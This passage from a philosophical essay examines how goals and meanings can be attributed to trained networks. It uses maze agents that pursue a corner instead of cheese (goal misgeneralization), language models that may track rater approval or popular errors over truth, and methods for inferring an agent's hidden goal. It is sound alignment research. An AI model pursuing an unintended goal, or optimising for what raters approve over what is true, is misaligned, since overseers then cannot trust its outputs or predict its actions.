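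Finally, the programmer uses the bank's overall financial health as the only feedback. Profits rise, but nobody knows what the system is looking for. Cappelen and Dever doubt that its "yes" now means "this loan will improve the bank's health". They compare the system with a human adviser who has the same task. If we asked the adviser what he looks for in an application and he said "loans that will improve the bank's health", we would think he was hiding something. He must be looking for some other property, and looking for it because doing so helps the bank. They write that the overall goal "gives the reason for his rules having the content that they do", but doesn't set that content.

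This is close to the role claim, and it seems right about the adviser. It can also be consistent with the earlier suggestion that new feedback changed what "yes" meant, because the feedback also changed which patterns in the applications the system responds to, and that could explain the change in meaning. If two kinds of feedback produced exactly the same network, the comparison with the adviser suggests that the network would represent the same property either way. By the same reasoning, if the mouse's network responds to the corner, the cheese explains why it does so, but the network's state is not about the cheese.

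Jaeger would deny that the mouse has a goal of its own, since he thinks an algorithm has only the purposes that people give it. On his view, the trip to the corner is just a failure to do what somebody wanted. He could add that a river reliably reaches the sea without aiming at it. His position on goals is reasonable, but the makers' purposes are still not a good guide to what the mouse's states mean. We can't use those purposes to predict where the mouse will go next, and the two designers who share a training run have different purposes for the same states.

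### Predicting text and giving good answers

A similar ambiguity arises for language models. Most of the text a model learns from is true, so a state that is active for "Austin is the capital of Texas" could mean "this is true" or "this is what people write". Only the second meaning fits a popular mistake, such as the claim that goldfish remember things for only three seconds. A model that learns only to predict text will do better if it expects people to repeat the mistake.

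Goldstein and Levinstein accept that learning to predict text puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about functions relies instead on later training on ratings of the model's answers. But ratings introduce a third candidate, "a rater would approve of this", and raters can share the mistake about goldfish. The argument is therefore strongest where the reward depends on whether an answer is right, as when a program checks the solution to a maths problem.

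Later training may also not replace what a network learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape. Most learned to find one object, then another in a second stage of training. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes absent from its training.

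The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. Agents still valued features of their first object after the second stage, and when the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. So "the goal of training" may not refer to a single goal. These are small networks that choose between shapes, and it would be risky to assume that language models behave the same way. Still, a state that first helped a model predict text might keep that function after acquiring another.

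Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons to think that a model's states can be about more than what it was trained to predict. In one study they describe, Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences of symbols generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activity carried information about those hidden states, including information about symbols beyond the next one. In another, Gurnee and Tegmark could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of Llama-2 models, which had learned only from text. Information about where a city is presumably helps a model predict what people write about it. So a state can be about a city even though the goal it serves is about words, just as the toad's retinal cells can be about movement even though they help it get food.

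Some of this evidence fits *structural* theories, on which states get their content from structural correspondences, the matches between relations that Shea also uses. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an older language model, grids with a single 1 among zeros and a few examples of how to name the 1's position. The model could then name other positions. After examples that covered only north and east, it could also name south and west, even when the researchers had rotated the whole scheme so that the names no longer matched their usual directions.

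On a structural theory, the model's states could be about directions whatever the purpose of the training. But the rotated grids also show that structure doesn't settle which direction is which. If we turn a map by ninety degrees, all the distances on it still match the ground, so we can't tell from the distances which way is north. In the experiment, the examples in the prompt settled the orientation. They were part of the model's input, so the purpose alone didn't select the content.

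Training for one goal can also produce very different steps. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. At first the network memorised individual sums. Later it used a general method that amounts to placing the numbers around a circle and adding them there. The objective was the same throughout, so it can't explain why the network's method changed.

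### Reading goals from steps, and steps from goals

An outside observer often has to work out a system's goal and the meaning of its steps together. If we assume the mouse wants cheese, we read its inner state as "cheese there" and call it mistaken when the corner is empty. If we assume it wants the corner, we read the same state as "corner there" and call it correct. The mouse's next move then seems to confirm whichever assumption we made.

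Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization uses probabilities to infer a goal from a path. We can write the comparison between two goals as follows:

P(corner | path) / P(cheese | path) = [P(path | corner) / P(path | cheese)] × [P(corner) / P(cheese)]

The last fraction compares how likely the two goals seemed before we saw the path. The fraction before it compares how well they predict the path. When the cheese is in the corner, both goals predict the same paths, so that fraction is 1 and seeing the path doesn't change how likely each goal seems, even after 100,000 such mazes.

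Once the cheese is moved away from the corner, the mouse's choices are evidence of which one it seeks. Suppose that at a fork between the two, a corner-seeking mouse goes to the corner 90% of the time and a cheese-seeking mouse 10% of the time. Each trip to the corner then multiplies the odds that the mouse seeks the corner rather than the cheese by nine, and three such trips multiply them by 729. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds the experiment, distinguishes changes to a maze that move the cheese from changes that leave it in place. Only moving the cheese can show which goal the mouse has, so an observer who varied just the walls would never find out.

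Behaviour in new mazes still needs careful interpretation. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* notes that even an agent moving at random in its small mazes usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. Langosco and colleagues deal with this in their definition by also checking whether any goal predicts the path better than fixed reactions to the surroundings would. The formula also compares only the goals we put into it, and the mouse that went for the cheese in 71.4% of mazes fits neither of my two imaginary mice.

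Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that problems of this kind can't be fully solved. They discuss a *behavioural* approach, which attributes a goal to a system to the extent that the goal predicts the system's choices. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path serves the goal of getting cheese equally well, so a mouse that pursues cheese looks the same as one that wanders. If the mouse goes to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or cheese right now.

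A *mechanistic* approach looks for the goal inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might be looking for cheese even if it registers only that it is looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its connection strengths. The classifier did no better than chance.

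Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in networks and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their experiment is weak support for this, because the networks only sorted points into groups, and they accept that the classifier's limitations might explain the result. Mini and colleagues learned more by studying a network's activity while it was working. The argument about kinds of cheese is better, but it shows only that we can't always choose between very similar goals. When the cheese and the corner are far apart, we can still find out which one a mouse prefers.

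We can't tell by moving the cheese whether the mouse wants the corner or wants cheese and wrongly believes it is in the corner, since it would move the same way in either case. With a real mouse, we could let it discover that the corner was empty and see whether it searched elsewhere. This agent has no memory of earlier moves, so it can't learn from finding the corner empty.

If the mouse went to the corner because it was wrong about where the cheese was, the network's cheese-tracking channels should mark the corner on those trips. If they mark the cheese's actual location, the better explanation is that the network registers the cheese and the mouse goes to the corner anyway. We can use the channels as evidence because the researchers identified them without having to decide what the mouse wanted. They moved the cheese and saw which activations moved with it, then changed those activations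 and saw where the mouse went.

Researchers can use the same two methods on language models. They can ask questions on which the true answer, the popular answer and the answer that raters prefer all differ. They can also change an internal state and see whether the model's answers on several tasks change to match, as they did when they swapped "France" for "China". Neither method can test for a goal that nobody has thought of. Langosco and colleagues had to think of letting the character run through the wall before they could show that the CoinRun actor wasn't aiming for it.
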